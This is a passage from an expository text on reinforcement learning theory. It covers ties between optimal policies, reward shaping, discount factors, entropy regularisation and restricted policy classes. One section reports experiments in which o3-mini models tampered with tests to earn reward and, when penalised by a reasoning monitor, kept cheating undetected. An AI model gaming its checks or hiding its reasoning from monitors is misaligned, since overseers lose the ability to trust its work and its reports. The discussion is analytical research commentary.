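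Boone and Tuynman point out that the first step doesn't depend on the notion of optimality, so ties also prevent stopping in discounted problems. In the version of our example where the reward for staying in A is 1.8, both actions in A give the same return. A learner that has to estimate this reward can't certify either action as optimal, because staying would be a mistake if the true reward were slightly lower, and going would be a mistake if it were slightly higher. Boone and Tuynman think it is more promising to ask for a nearly optimal policy. With any positive tolerance, the learner can stop with either action in A once its estimates are close enough.

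## What the reward settles about behaviour and what it leaves open

The rewards and discount factor of an MDP determine v* and the best actions in each state, and therefore which policies are optimal. If several policies are optimal, the rewards and discount factor don't determine which one the agent will follow. In the version of the two-state example where staying in A gives a reward of 1.8, an agent that starts in A can leave at once or never leave, and both choices are optimal. Which one it makes depends on something else, such as the policy from which policy iteration started.

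### Different rewards, same request

The unit of reward is arbitrary, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

If the run never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1−γ) to every value. Subtracting 3 from each reward in the original example leaves no positive rewards and lowers v* from (18, 20) to (−12, −10), but go/stay is still the only optimal stationary policy. If the run can end, adding a constant can change the optimal policy. The earlier agent, which can wait for a reward of 0 or end the run for a reward of 1, should finish at once when γ = 0.9. Adding 1 to both rewards makes waiting for ever worth 10 and finishing worth 2, so the agent should never finish.

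Designers also change rewards on purpose to guide a learner towards good behaviour sooner, but this, called reward shaping, can go wrong. Klassen's (2016) slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a bicycle on a row of positions leading to a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 and every other move gives −1. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forward gives 2 and a move back still gives −1. Each round trip then gives a total of 1, so without discounting the agent does better by riding back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. It drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

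Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that can't do this damage. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. Over a run that starts in s₀, the discounted sum of these bonuses is

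[γΦ(S₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(S₂) − Φ(S₁)] + γ²[γΦ(S₃) − Φ(S₂)] + …

All the potentials after the first cancel, except for a leftover term γ^T × Φ(S_T) that tends to 0. The sum is therefore −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Every policy, including those with memory, loses exactly Φ(s₀) of its value from s₀, so the order of the policies is the same as before. (If a run can end, the potential of the end state must be 0. Otherwise the sum would depend on when the run ended.)

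Klassen's slides give a different proof. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman optimality equation for action values shows that q*(s, a) − Φ(s) solves the equation for the new rewards, and that equation has only one solution. Every action value in a state falls by the same amount, so the gaps between actions don't change. *Reward Shaping* (2025), a chapter of lecture notes, points out that shaping therefore also preserves near-optimality, so a policy that was 0.1 short of the optimum is still 0.1 short.

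Here are the rewards of the two-state example, with γ = 0.9, before and after two choices of potential.

| State and action | Original reward | With Φ = (0, 10) | With Φ = (18, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 1 | 1 | −0.8 |
| A, go | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| B, stay | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B, go | 3 | −7 | −0.8 |
| v* | (18, 20) | (18, 10) | (0, 0) |

An agent that always takes the larger immediate reward follows stay/go with the original rewards, but go/stay with either set of shaped rewards. In the last column the potential is v*, and each reward is the negative of its action's gap. The agent then doesn't need to look ahead, because the immediate reward already accounts for the action's effect on future rewards.

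A designer who knew v* wouldn't need to train anything, but a rough guess at v* can serve as a potential. In one grid world that Ng and colleagues used for experiments, each step gives a reward of −1, and an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. Their guess at v* was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward other than a potential-based bonus may lead to suboptimal actions unless we assume more about the MDP. Raising the reward for staying in A from 1 to 1.5 isn't potential-based, but go/stay is still optimal because the change is too small to make another policy better in this particular MDP. This doesn't contradict the converse, which is about changes that are safe whatever the other rewards are. *Reward Shaping* notes that the converse also needs an assumption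 about the transition probabilities, which Jenner and colleagues weakened in 2022, and that the sufficient half of the result has a forerunner in work by Porteus from 1975.

Shaping also explains why every policy is optimal when γ = 0.5. Give A the number 2 and B the number 4. Each of the original rewards then equals the number of the current state minus half the number of the next:

- Staying in A pays 2 − 1 = 1.
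- Going in A pays 2 − 2 = 0.
- Staying in B pays 4 − 2 = 2.
- Going in B pays 4 − 1 = 3.

The four rewards come from adding the bonuses for a potential of −2 at A and −4 at B to rewards of zero. Every run from A therefore has a return of 2, and every run from B has a return of 4. Although the four rewards are all different, every policy is optimal at this discount factor, just as it would be if all the rewards were zero.

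### The discount factor is part of the request

The same four rewards make go/stay the only optimal policy when γ = 0.9. Heading for B instead of A lowers the immediate reward by 1 but adds γD in later value, where D is the extra value of being in B. D is 2 under go/stay. It is also 2 under stay/go, because both states then lead to A and the rewards are 3 in B and 1 in A. Heading for B is therefore better when γ is above 1/2, and heading for A is better when it is below.

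So stay/go is optimal for every γ below 0.5 and go/stay for every γ above it. At γ = 0.4, stay/go earns 1.67 from A and 3.67 from B, while go/stay earns 1.33 and 3.33. At γ = 0.9, stay/go is the worst of the four policies. A table of rewards without a discount factor therefore doesn't fully specify the desired behaviour.

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a "two-choice MDP", in which the agent has a choice in only one state. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately, and going right gives a reward of 2 after five steps. If both routes take five steps to return to the start, and the reward of 2 arrives on the fifth, going right is better when 2γ⁴ is above 1, or γ is above about 0.84. Naik and colleagues observe that changing γ changes the problem for algorithms that act greedily on discounted values,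 although practitioners often treat γ as a setting of the learning algorithm and tune it until training works well. In the example, going right gives twice as much reward per step in the long run, but an agent with γ = 0.8 will go left every time.

*Blackwell Optimality*, a chapter of course notes, describes a server with two classes of customer who arrive at random. The server earns more for serving the first class, and it can't interrupt a service once it has begun. If it has enough capacity for everyone, one of two rules is optimal at any interest rate. Under both rules, it serves a first-class customer whenever one is waiting. When none is, it serves the second class under one rule and stands idle under the other, in case a first-class customer arrives. Serving both classes is optimal at low interest rates, but at a high enough rate it may be optimal never to serve the second class.

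In a finite MDP, at least one deterministic stationary policy is optimal for every discount factor γ between some threshold and 1, the range that corresponds to low interest rates. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal. The proof in the notes uses the fact that there are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, and that each policy's value from each state is a rational function of γ (one polynomial divided by another). The value has this form because it comes from solving linear equations whose coefficients are linear in γ.

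For any two policies and a starting state, the difference between their values is also a rational function of γ, so it is either 0 for every γ or 0 at only finitely many points. Above the last of these points, the better policy stays better. With finitely many policies and states there are finitely many comparisons, so above some threshold none of them changes. A policy that is optimal for one γ above the threshold is therefore optimal for every γ above it. In the example, the value of go/stay minus that of stay/go is (2γ − 1)/(1 − γ) from either state. This is 0 only at γ = 0.5, so go/stay is Blackwell optimal with a threshold of 0.5.

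A Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest long-run average reward. A designer who cares about the long run therefore needs γ to be close enough to 1, which Naik and colleagues say is difficult for two reasons. Most algorithms that learn discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1, and the threshold γ must exceed depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. No fixed γ below 1 is high enough for every MDP. If the two routes in their example took a hundred steps instead of five, the threshold would rise from 0.84 to about 0.993.

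### Small changes in reward, large changes in behaviour

If each reward changes by at most ε, every policy's value changes by at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1−γ), and therefore so does the optimal value v* in each state. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves the same bound for optimal action values. With γ = 0.9, changing each reward by at most 0.001 changes v* by at most 0.01 in any state.

No such bound holds for behaviour. Suppose that the reward for staying in A is close to 1.8:

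| Reward for staying in A | v* from A | Optimal behaviour from A |
|---|---|---|
| 1.799 | 18 | Leave at once |
| 1.8 | 18 | Anything, as long as the agent stays in B once it gets there |
| 1.801 | 18.01 | Stay for ever |

Choosing a suboptimal policy here loses little reward. An agent that stays for ever when the reward is 1.799 earns 17.99 instead of 18. In general, a policy that was optimal before the change loses at most 2ε/(1−γ) after it. The jump matters only if somebody cares about something the reward doesn't measure, such as which state the agent ends up in.

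Xu treats the choice of an optimal policy as a function of the reward and asks where this function is continuous. It is continuous if every state has exactly one best action, for the given reward and for all rewards close to it. In a finite MDP, the optimal policy then doesn't change at all when the changes in reward are small enough. With the original rewards and γ = 0.9, the best action in each state is better than the other by 0.8. Go/stay remains optimal as long as no reward changes by more than about 0.21, even if the changes combine in the least favourable way.

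At a tie the function is discontinuous. Xu's proof avoids having to trace the effects of a changed reward through the Bellman equation. It changes the action values first and then finds rewards that produce them. For any list of action values q, the rewards

r(s, a) = q(s, a) − γ × (the average over the next state of its highest action value)

make q satisfy the optimality equation, so q is optimal for them. In the tied example both actions in A have a value of 18. To break the tie in favour of staying, we raise the first value to 18 + ε. The formula then gives a reward of 1.8 + 0.1ε for staying in A and 3 − 0.9ε for going in B, and leaves the other two rewards alone. As ε shrinks, these rewards approach the originals, but staying is the only best action in A for every positive ε. A similar change breaks the tie in favour of going. So whichever action a rule selects at the tie, there are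 rewards as close as we like for which it must select the other.

Choosing uniformly at random among the best actions doesn't stop the policy from jumping. If m actions are tied, each has probability 1/m, and an arbitrarily small change in the reward can raise one of them to 1. Xu measures the jump by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Here that distance is (m − 1)/m, which is at least 1/2 because a tie involves at least two actions.

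### From the theorem to language models

Xu is mainly interested in large language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often train them further by reinforcement learning, with a reward for answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. Xu models this as an MDP in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added. The number of texts up to any maximum length is finite, so the theorems apply.

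Ties are likely in this MDP. If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, every line of reasoning that reaches the right answer gets the same reward, whether long or short, sound or made up afterwards. By the tie-breaking argument above, an arbitrarily small extra reward can make any one of the tied actions strictly best. Another result describes what Xu calls the "clever slacker". Suppose the designer's true reward is the training reward plus a missing part. If a policy that is optimal for the training reward reaches a state where another action is also optimal for that reward but would increase the missing part, the policy isn't optimal for the true reward. In the tied example, let the missing part be a reward of 0.1 for going in A. Staying in A for ever is optimal for the training reward but earns 18 in true reward, while go/stay earns 18.1.

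These are theorems about exactly optimal policies. Xu then uses them to reinterpret experiments by other researchers, and here the support is weaker.

In one experiment, OpenAI trained o3-mini models on coding tasks. When the grader checked only whether the tests passed, the models learned to tamper with the tests, and the rate of attempted cheating reached nearly 80%. A stricter grader that penalised tampering prevented this. In a related experiment, the researchers kept the weak grader but added a penalty whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in the model's written reasoning. The model solved more tasks honestly than it did without the penalty, but it still cheated, and the monitor almost never detected it.

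An incomplete reward explains the first result well without any discontinuity, since tampering earned reward and training therefore favoured it. Xu proposes that the second result came from a jump between two nearly tied strategies, open cheating and hidden cheating. But the theorem concerns arbitrarily small changes in reward. Xu concedes that nobody knows how large the change was here, and a large change can alter the optimal policy without any tie.

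Other cases resemble the clever slacker rather than the cliff. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, to reason, using a reward that counted only correctness. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.59% to 28.39%, but the share of answers that met all of the user's constraints, such as those on length and format, fell from 15.95% to 10.48%. Wen and colleagues found that training on human preferences raised performance as judged by human evaluators by 9.4 points, while actual performance fell by 1.8 points.

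Xu's example of a useful tie-breaker comes from Aggarwal and Welleck, who gave a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracted 0.0003 for each token by which its reasoning missed a requested length. The model learned to control the length of its reasoning and reasoned at least as well as the comparison models. The penalty separates correct answers of different lengths, but it isn't small. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, and a correct answer that misses by more than about 3,333 tokens scores less than a wrong answer of the requested length.

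Xu also ran perturbation experiments, starting from a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. Training used three classes of prompt (safety, human values and general), each with its own reward model, a program trained to score answers. To apply the theorem, Xu assumes that the model in effect optimises a weighted sum of the three rewards, with weights that depend on the text so far but don't change when the rewards do.

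| Model | Reward models | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model-1 | Original three | Full set |
| Model-2 | Safety reward slightly modified, other two unchanged | Full set |
| Model-3 | Same as Model-1 | About 200 ambiguous prompts removed |

Human annotators found the removed prompts hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Xu reports that Model-2 and Model-3 performed very differently from Model-1 on safety and human-values benchmarks that differed from the training data.

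We would expect this from a policy near a tie, but we might also see it without one. Xu doesn't report how much the safety reward changed, and describes only one model for each condition. Two training runs with the same rewards and data can also produce different policies because the algorithm samples its data at random, which Xu discusses elsewhere in the paper. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the reward. Model-3 kept the same reward models and changed only the data, so it tests something different. Xu acknowledges that the theory's quantitative predictions still haven't been tested systematically.

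### Paying for randomness

One way to remove the jumps is to change the objective. Entropy regularisation adds a bonus for randomising, so that the agent maximises the expected value of

Σ_t γ^t × [r(S_t, A_t) + α × H(π(· | S_t))].

Here H is the entropy of the action probabilities in the current state, −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s). It is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. The *temperature* α > 0 sets the weight of entropy relative to reward.

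The maximum in the Bellman optimality equation then becomes a smooth function of the action values,

v(s) = α log Σ_a exp(q(s, a)/α),

and exactly one stationary policy is optimal:

π(a | s) = exp(q(s, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(q(s, b)/α).

This is the softmax policy, which gives every action some probability and gives more to actions with higher values. The action values q include future entropy bonuses. The policy is unique because the entropy term is strictly concave, so a mixture of two different sets of action probabilities has more entropy than the weighted average of their entropies.

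Xu proves that if the rewards change by at most ε, the action probabilities in each state move by at most ε/(2α(1−γ)) in total variation. The policy therefore changes continuously with the rewards instead of jumping, though a lower temperature α allows larger changes.

The table below shows the solutions to these equations for the tied example, where staying in A has a reward of 1.8 and γ = 0.9. The last two columns exclude the entropy bonus.

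| Temperature α | Probability of going in A | Probability of staying in B | Reward value from A | Reward value from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.166 | 0.998 | 17.99 | 19.99 |
| 1 | 0.413 | 0.610 | 16.59 | 18.21 |

At α = 0.1, changing the reward for staying in A by 0.001 in either direction moves the probability of going between about 0.160 and 0.171. Without the bonus, it would jump between 1 and 0. The loss in reward is under 0.02. At α = 1, the loss is about 1.4 starting from A and 1.8 starting from B, because the agent often chooses to go when in B and loses 0.8 each time.

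The two actions in A have equal reward values, but the agent stays more often than it leaves. In A it can keep collecting entropy bonuses without losing reward, while randomising in B would lose it a lot of reward. As α approaches 0, the probability s of staying in A approaches the solution of s + s¹⁰ = 1, which is about 0.835. Entropy regularisation thus breaks the tie in favour of states that leave more good options open, which may or may not be what the designer wanted.

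The bonus also changes which rewards are equivalent. Potential-based shaping still leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because it lowers every policy's total by the same amount as before, but scaling the rewards can now change the optimal policy. Multiplying all rewards by 10 at a temperature of 1 has the same effect on behaviour as lowering the temperature to 0.1, so the unit of reward is no longer arbitrary.

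Developers of language models more often use a related penalty, proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's token probabilities and those it had before reinforcement learning. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. As Xu notes, this penalty breaks ties in favour of the behaviour closest to the original model's. If the coefficient is small, a slight change in reward can still change behaviour sharply. Xu's training runs used a coefficient of 0.001. At that value, in the exact solution of the penalised problem, an advantage of 0.01 in action value multiplies the relative odds of an action by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

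### Optimal policies and trained policies

The policies discussed so far have been optimal, or optimal apart from a bonus. Whether a training algorithm produces an optimal policy depends on the algorithm and on what happens during training.

Value iteration converges to v*, but it requires the rewards and transition probabilities and must update every state. Q-learning is a standard method when these are unknown. It keeps a table with an estimate of every action value. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken part of the way towards the reward received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. The step size is the fraction of the distance it moves. In a finite MDP with bounded rewards and γ below 1, the estimates converge to the optimal action values with probability 1 if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes for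 each entry have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The infinite sum lets the estimates move as far as necessary from their initial values, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise average out.

Even then, only the estimates are guaranteed to converge. If two actions have equal value and the rewards are noisy, which one has the higher estimate may keep changing.

The condition on exploration is easy to break. Suppose a learner in the original example starts in A with all its estimates at 0, stays on its first step, and afterwards always takes the action with the highest estimate. Its estimate for staying becomes positive while its estimate for going remains 0, so it never goes. The estimate for staying climbs towards 10, and the learner never discovers that going is worth 18.

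With the shaped rewards for Φ = (18, 20), the same learner's first stay earns −0.8, so its estimate for staying falls below 0 and on the next step the learner goes. The two sets of rewards have the same optimal policies, but this learner ends up with a different policy under each. Shaping is useful because it can change the result of training in this way, so knowing the set of optimal policies isn't enough to predict that result.

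In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an Alignment Forum essay, Alex Turner argues that AI safety researchers have blurred this distinction. He focuses mainly on policy-gradient methods, which adjust a neural network's parameters to make rewarded actions more likely. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward, and argues that training won't generally produce one.

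Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. If the robot later works out that the button causes these updates, it won't necessarily try to press the button itself. Its training hasn't strengthened any computations aimed at pressing the button, and pressing it wouldn't put any rubbish away.

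Turner argues that convergence theorems don't guarantee that a real agent will eventually learn a reward-maximising policy, because they require the agent to try everything. If they applied to people, he says, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would force us to travel there and take it. A real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, and one that can foresee how an experience would affect its goals may avoid that experience.

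He also considers the argument that training selects for policies with high reward. Training does select for them, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a trained agent always earned its reward by reaching a goal, and the goal was always the only red object in sight, then policies that seek reward, the goal or red objects would all have done equally well in training. As in the ties discussed earlier, these policies differ only in states that the agent never reached.

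Turner hedges the conclusion. He thinks that reward can become an agent's goal, that some people do value it for its own sake, and that the choice of algorithm may matter. One commenter agreed that it is probably wrong to describe learned policies purely as optimising something, but doubted Turner's particular exceptions. The commenter pointed out that deep reinforcement learning typically uses gradient descent to look for policies that obtain a lot of reward.

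The later o3-mini experiments are consistent with both views in this disagreement. When the models could get the reward without doing the task, they did, which is the choice that defines a reward optimizer. But they had tried tampering during training and been rewarded for it, so Turner's mechanism predicts the same behaviour. To separate the two views, we would need to know what such a model does when it meets a way of getting reward that its training never reinforced. The experiments do show that a model can learn to exploit a flawed reward without trying every action in every state, as long as it comes across the flaw often enough for training to reinforce exploiting it.

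## When the agent cannot carry out every policy

The existence proof combined policies state by state, which works only if the agent can choose its action in each state independently. Many real agents can't do this. A robot's sensors may give the same reading in two different places, and a neural network with a million parameters can't store a separate choice for each of a trillion states. Training the network to act differently in one state usually changes what it does in others.

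If a restriction only forbids certain actions in certain states, the result is a smaller MDP, and the theorem still applies to it. The theorem can fail when the choice in one state limits the choice in another.

### Two states that look the same

Suppose the agent in the two-state example can't tell A from B. A stationary policy must then stay with the same probability p in both states and go with probability 1 − p. These policies include stay/stay (p = 1) and go/go (p = 0), but not go/stay.

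Let a and b be the policy's values from A and B, with γ = 0.9. Then

a = p(1 + 0.9a) + (1 − p)(0.9b),

b = p(2 + 0.9b) + (1 − p)(3 + 0.9a).

Adding the equations gives a + b = 3 + 0.9(a + b), so a + b = 30 for every p. Subtracting the first from the second, and writing d for b − a, gives d = 3 − 2p + 0.9(2p − 1)d, so

d = (3 − 2p)/(1.9 − 1.8p).

The values are therefore 15 − d/2 from A and 15 + d/2 from B.

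| Probability of staying, p | d | Value from A | Value from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 | 14.21 | 15.79 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 4.29 | 12.86 | 17.14 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The derivative of d with respect to p is 1.6/(1.9 − 1.8p)², which is always positive. Raising p therefore helps an agent that starts in B and hurts one that starts in A by the same amount. Of any two policies in the class, each is better from one starting state and worse from the other, so all of them are unbeaten and none is optimal.

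### The case against discounting

Naik and colleagues turn this difficulty into a general objection. They define an optimisation problem as a set of feasible solutions and a function that gives each solution a number. Discounted optimality has no such function, because it compares policies state by state. This doesn't matter if the agent can represent every policy, since one of them is best in every state. But large problems need function approximation, which describes the policy with far fewer parameters than there are states. The agent then usually can't represent the optimal policy, and should look for the best policy that it can represent. Naik and colleagues argue that no representable policy is usually best, and conclude that discounting is incompatible with function approximation in tasks that never end.

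The two-state example confirms the central step, which usually holds but has exceptions. If the optimal policy chose the same action in A and B, hiding the difference between them would not lower the agent's expected return.

The step also has little to do with discounting. Naik and colleagues say that episodic tasks avoid the problem because the total reward in an episode is a natural objective. But that total is a single number only if we count from the state in which episodes begin. If we asked for a representable policy that is best from every state of an episodic task, there might again be none. Their argument therefore depends on whether a task that never ends can also be judged from its starting state.

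### Weighting the starting states

Suppose we do judge it that way, and the agent starts in A with probability w. The policy's average value is then

w(15 − d/2) + (1 − w)(15 + d/2) = 15 + (1/2 − w)d.

If w is above 1/2, the best policy has the smallest d, so it always goes. If w is below 1/2, the best policy always stays. If w equals 1/2, every policy scores 15.

Montúfar and Rauh show in *Geometry of Policy Improvement* that, for any fixed starting distribution and any γ below 1, some stationary policy based on observations achieves the highest expected discounted reward among all such policies. This maximum exists because the expected reward changes continuously with the action probabilities, which range over a closed and bounded set. Policy-gradient methods maximise this kind of objective.

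Naik and colleagues reject this reply because they think it gives too much importance to the early part of the agent's life. The agent may never return to its starting states, and the states it meets later may look nothing like them. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) had already made the same objection in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. Naik and colleagues point out that someone would have to supply any other fixed weights, such as equal ones, as extra information, and they leave that case aside.

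A drawback of weighting the start is that the best available policy can change as the agent moves. In the example, the best available policy for an agent that starts in A is to always go, but one step later the agent is in B, where it is to always stay. A designer who could see the state and chose again after every move would keep revising the policy. This can't happen when every policy is available, because go/stay is best from both states.

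How much this matters depends on what γ stands for. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) distinguish environments with their own discount factor from those where the designer adds one. If γ = 0.9 means a one-in-ten chance that the run ends after each step, a run lasts ten steps on average and the value from the start is exactly the expected total reward. It is then right to give early steps more weight, because later ones may never happen. However, they warn that a constant γ may misrepresent a termination risk that depends on states or actions. If a machine will run for years and γ only keeps the sums finite, Naik and colleagues' objection is much stronger.

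### Average reward as the score

Naik and colleagues recommend maximising the average reward per step instead. Let f(s) be the long-run fraction of time that the agent spends in state s under a policy π, and let r_π(s) be the policy's expected reward there. The average reward is Σ_s f(s) r_π(s), and it is closely related to discounted values:

Σ_s f(s) r_π(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_s f(s) v^π(s).

If the starting state is drawn at random with probabilities f(s), the state at every later time has the same distribution, so the expected reward at every step equals the average reward. The expected discounted sum of rewards is then the average reward divided by 1 − γ. Weighting discounted values by the fraction of time the agent spends in each state therefore gives the same ranking of policies for every γ.

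In the example, an agent that stays with any probability p below 1 spends half its time in each state. Its expected reward is p in A and 3 − p in B, so its average reward is 1.5, which equals 0.1 × 15. These policies are therefore all equal by average reward, including the one that always goes and the one that stays 999 times in 1,000.

The bias, the usual tie-breaker, doesn't help here because it also has one value per state. At p = 0 the biases from A and B are −0.75 and 0.75, and at p = 0.5 they are −1 and 1. The first policy has the higher bias from A and the second has the higher bias from B, so the policies are again incomparable.

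At p = 1 the agent never leaves its starting state, so its average reward also depends on where it starts (1 from A and 2 from B). Dewanto and Gallagher call an MDP *unichain* if, under every stationary policy, the agent can end up for good in only one set of states. The two-state example isn't unichain, because under stay/stay the agent can end up in either state. Naik and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the long-run distribution doesn't depend on the starting state.

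Without that assumption, their claim that some representable policy always maximizes average reward can fail. If the reward for going in B is 2 instead of 3, the average reward for p below 1 is 1 + p/2, which approaches 1.5 as p approaches 1. But at p = 1, an agent that starts in A averages only 1. No policy in the class is therefore optimal from A, because each is worse than some other.

Montúfar and Rauh trace the problem to policies that aren't *irreducible*. A policy is irreducible if an agent that follows it can get from any state to any other. If some available policies aren't irreducible, average reward can jump as the action probabilities change, and an optimal policy need not exist. The discounted value from a fixed start never jumps. With the changed reward and γ = 0.9, the best policy from A stays with probability 0.83 and earns 12.71. The best probability is 0.93 at γ = 0.99 and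 0.98 at γ = 0.999. It approaches 1 as γ does, but at probability 1 the agent never leaves A. Montúfar and Rauh prove that if every policy is irreducible and none makes the agent visit states at fixed intervals, the discounted optima converge to policies with the highest average reward.

Ranking policies by average reward can also contradict dominance. With the original rewards and γ = 0.4, stay/go strictly dominates go/stay, but its long-run average reward is 1, while that of go/stay is 2. This can happen because the weights f(s) in the identity depend on the policy. Replacing discounted value with average reward therefore changes the goal, as well as settling comparisons that dominance leaves open.

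So Naik and colleagues are right that dominance alone gives no objective for a restricted class of policies. But averaging a policy's value over a starting distribution does give one, and average reward guarantees an optimum only under assumptions of its own.

Later work has used their argument mainly as a reason to adopt average reward. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) repeats it as motivation. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) also maximises average reward because the discounted ordering is partial, and adds that its "optimal policy" is technically the best representable policy. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) makes the narrower point that the discounted objective, unlike the average-reward objective, depends on the starting distribution.

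Practice has been slower to change. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) calls discounting a "crutch" for people who want good long-term average performance, but reports that few deep reinforcement learning algorithms exist for average reward. *EVAL* (2025) suggests that the lack of successful algorithms may be why average reward never became popular. Both papers propose new algorithms with an entropy bonus.

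### When one score is enough

If every policy is available again and each state has positive weight, a policy that maximises the weighted sum of its state values is optimal from every state, as *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) shows. Some policy attains v* in every state, so the highest possible sum is the weighted sum of v*. A policy's shortfall v*(s) − v^π(s) is never negative, so the policy reaches this maximum only if its shortfall is 0 in every state with positive weight. In the two-state example, go/stay is the only stationary policy that maximises the sum if both states have positive weight. If all the weight is on B, stay/stay also maximises it.

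A search that makes small improvements may still miss the maximum. Bhandari and Russo prove that a gradient method can't get stuck at a suboptimal policy in a finite MDP if all randomised stationary policies are available and the starting weights are suitable. This guarantee can fail when the class of policies is restricted, even if the class contains an optimal policy.

Their example has two states, left and right, and in each the agent chooses where to be next. Staying on the left costs 1, staying on the right costs nothing, and moving either way costs 2. If γ is above 1/2, choosing right in both states is optimal. The available policies choose right with the same probability θ in both states, so θ = 1 is optimal. With γ = 0.9 and equal starting weights, the expected discounted cost is

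10.5 + 17.5θ − 27θ².

This cost rises until θ is about 0.32 and then falls. A gradient method that starts below 0.32 therefore moves to θ = 0, where the cost is 10.5, although the cost at θ = 1 is only 1. Policy iteration would get from θ = 0 to θ = 1 by switching to right first in the right state and then in the left state. The intermediate policy treats the two states differently, so the restricted class doesn't contain it. Bhandari and Russo's guarantee therefore requires the class to be closed under policy improvement, among other conditions.

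Methods that approximate values can do even worse. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, give an example in which an agent goes left or right and then passes through two more states. The rewards total 0 on the left and 2 on the right. The approximation must give the first state on each path the same value as the second state on the other path.

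If the agent currently goes right, it correctly fits the values 2 and 3 to the first and second states on that path. The first state on the left also gets the value 3, so left looks better than right and the agent switches. On the left path, the correct values are 0 and −1. The first state on the right now gets the value −1, so the agent keeps going left. It always ends with the worse policy, although it can represent the better one and evaluate it without error. The method fits values to the states that the current policy visits, but chooses actions by comparing those values with the values of states that the policy doesn't visit.

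### From one state to all the others

Giving weight to every state can take a lot of computation in a large problem. In *Dynamic Programming: From Local Optimality to Global Optimality*, Stachurski, Yang and Yang give a condition under which it is enough to maximise the value from a single state x. In a finite problem, if a policy σ is optimal from x and irreducible, it is optimal from every state.

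The proof compares σ's own values with v*. For any number of steps n,

v^σ = T_σⁿ v^σ ≤ T_σⁿ v* ≤ Tⁿ v* = v*.

The superscript n means that we apply the operator n times. Both inequalities hold because the operators are monotone and T uses the best action. If σ is optimal from x, all the terms are equal at x. T_σⁿ v* and T_σⁿ v^σ involve the same rewards for the first n steps, so at x they differ only by γⁿ times the average shortfall of σ in the state it reaches after n steps, and this average must be 0. Since no shortfall is negative, σ is optimal from every state that it can reach from x. If σ is irreducible, it can reach every state, so it is optimal from all of them.

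The same inequalities give a bound when the maximisation is only approximate. If σ falls short by ε from x and reaches a state y after n steps with probability q, its shortfall from y is at most ε/(γⁿq). For γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01, n = 10 and q = 0.01, this bound is about 2.9. A policy that is almost perfect from x can therefore be much worse from states that it rarely reaches.

Irreducibility is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-state example, the policy go/stay never leaves B, but it is optimal from both states. The result also requires σ to be as good from x as every policy, not just those in a restricted class. If A and B look the same to the agent, always going is irreducible and is the best available policy from A, but it earns 14.21 from A instead of 18, so the theorem doesn't apply.

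Stachurski, Yang and Yang extend the result to continuous states and test it on a savings problem. In each period a person consumes part of their wealth, earns a random return on the rest and receives a random income. At first, returns and income can take any positive value, so the person can reach any range of wealth from any starting point. The researchers trained a neural network to choose consumption to maximise lifetime value from a single starting wealth of 1. Across the range of wealth, the resulting values and policy closely matched those from a standard method that solves the problem on a fine grid of wealth levels. Training from a starting wealth of 50 gave the same result.

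In another version, returns lie between 0.5 and 0.8 and income between 1 and 8. Someone who starts with a wealth of 1 can then never have more than 8/(1 − 0.8) = 40, even if they consume nothing. The trained network did well at low wealth but poorly at levels that can't be reached from the starting wealth, and longer training didn't help. Starting from a wealth of 50 improved the results over a wider range, though not at very high wealth.

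Both results agree with the theory, but Stachurski, Yang and Yang show them as graphs and do not measure the error. The experiment also falls slightly outside their assumptions, because the theorem requires bounded rewards and their utility function, −1/c for consumption c, falls without limit as c approaches 0.

### Acting on observations

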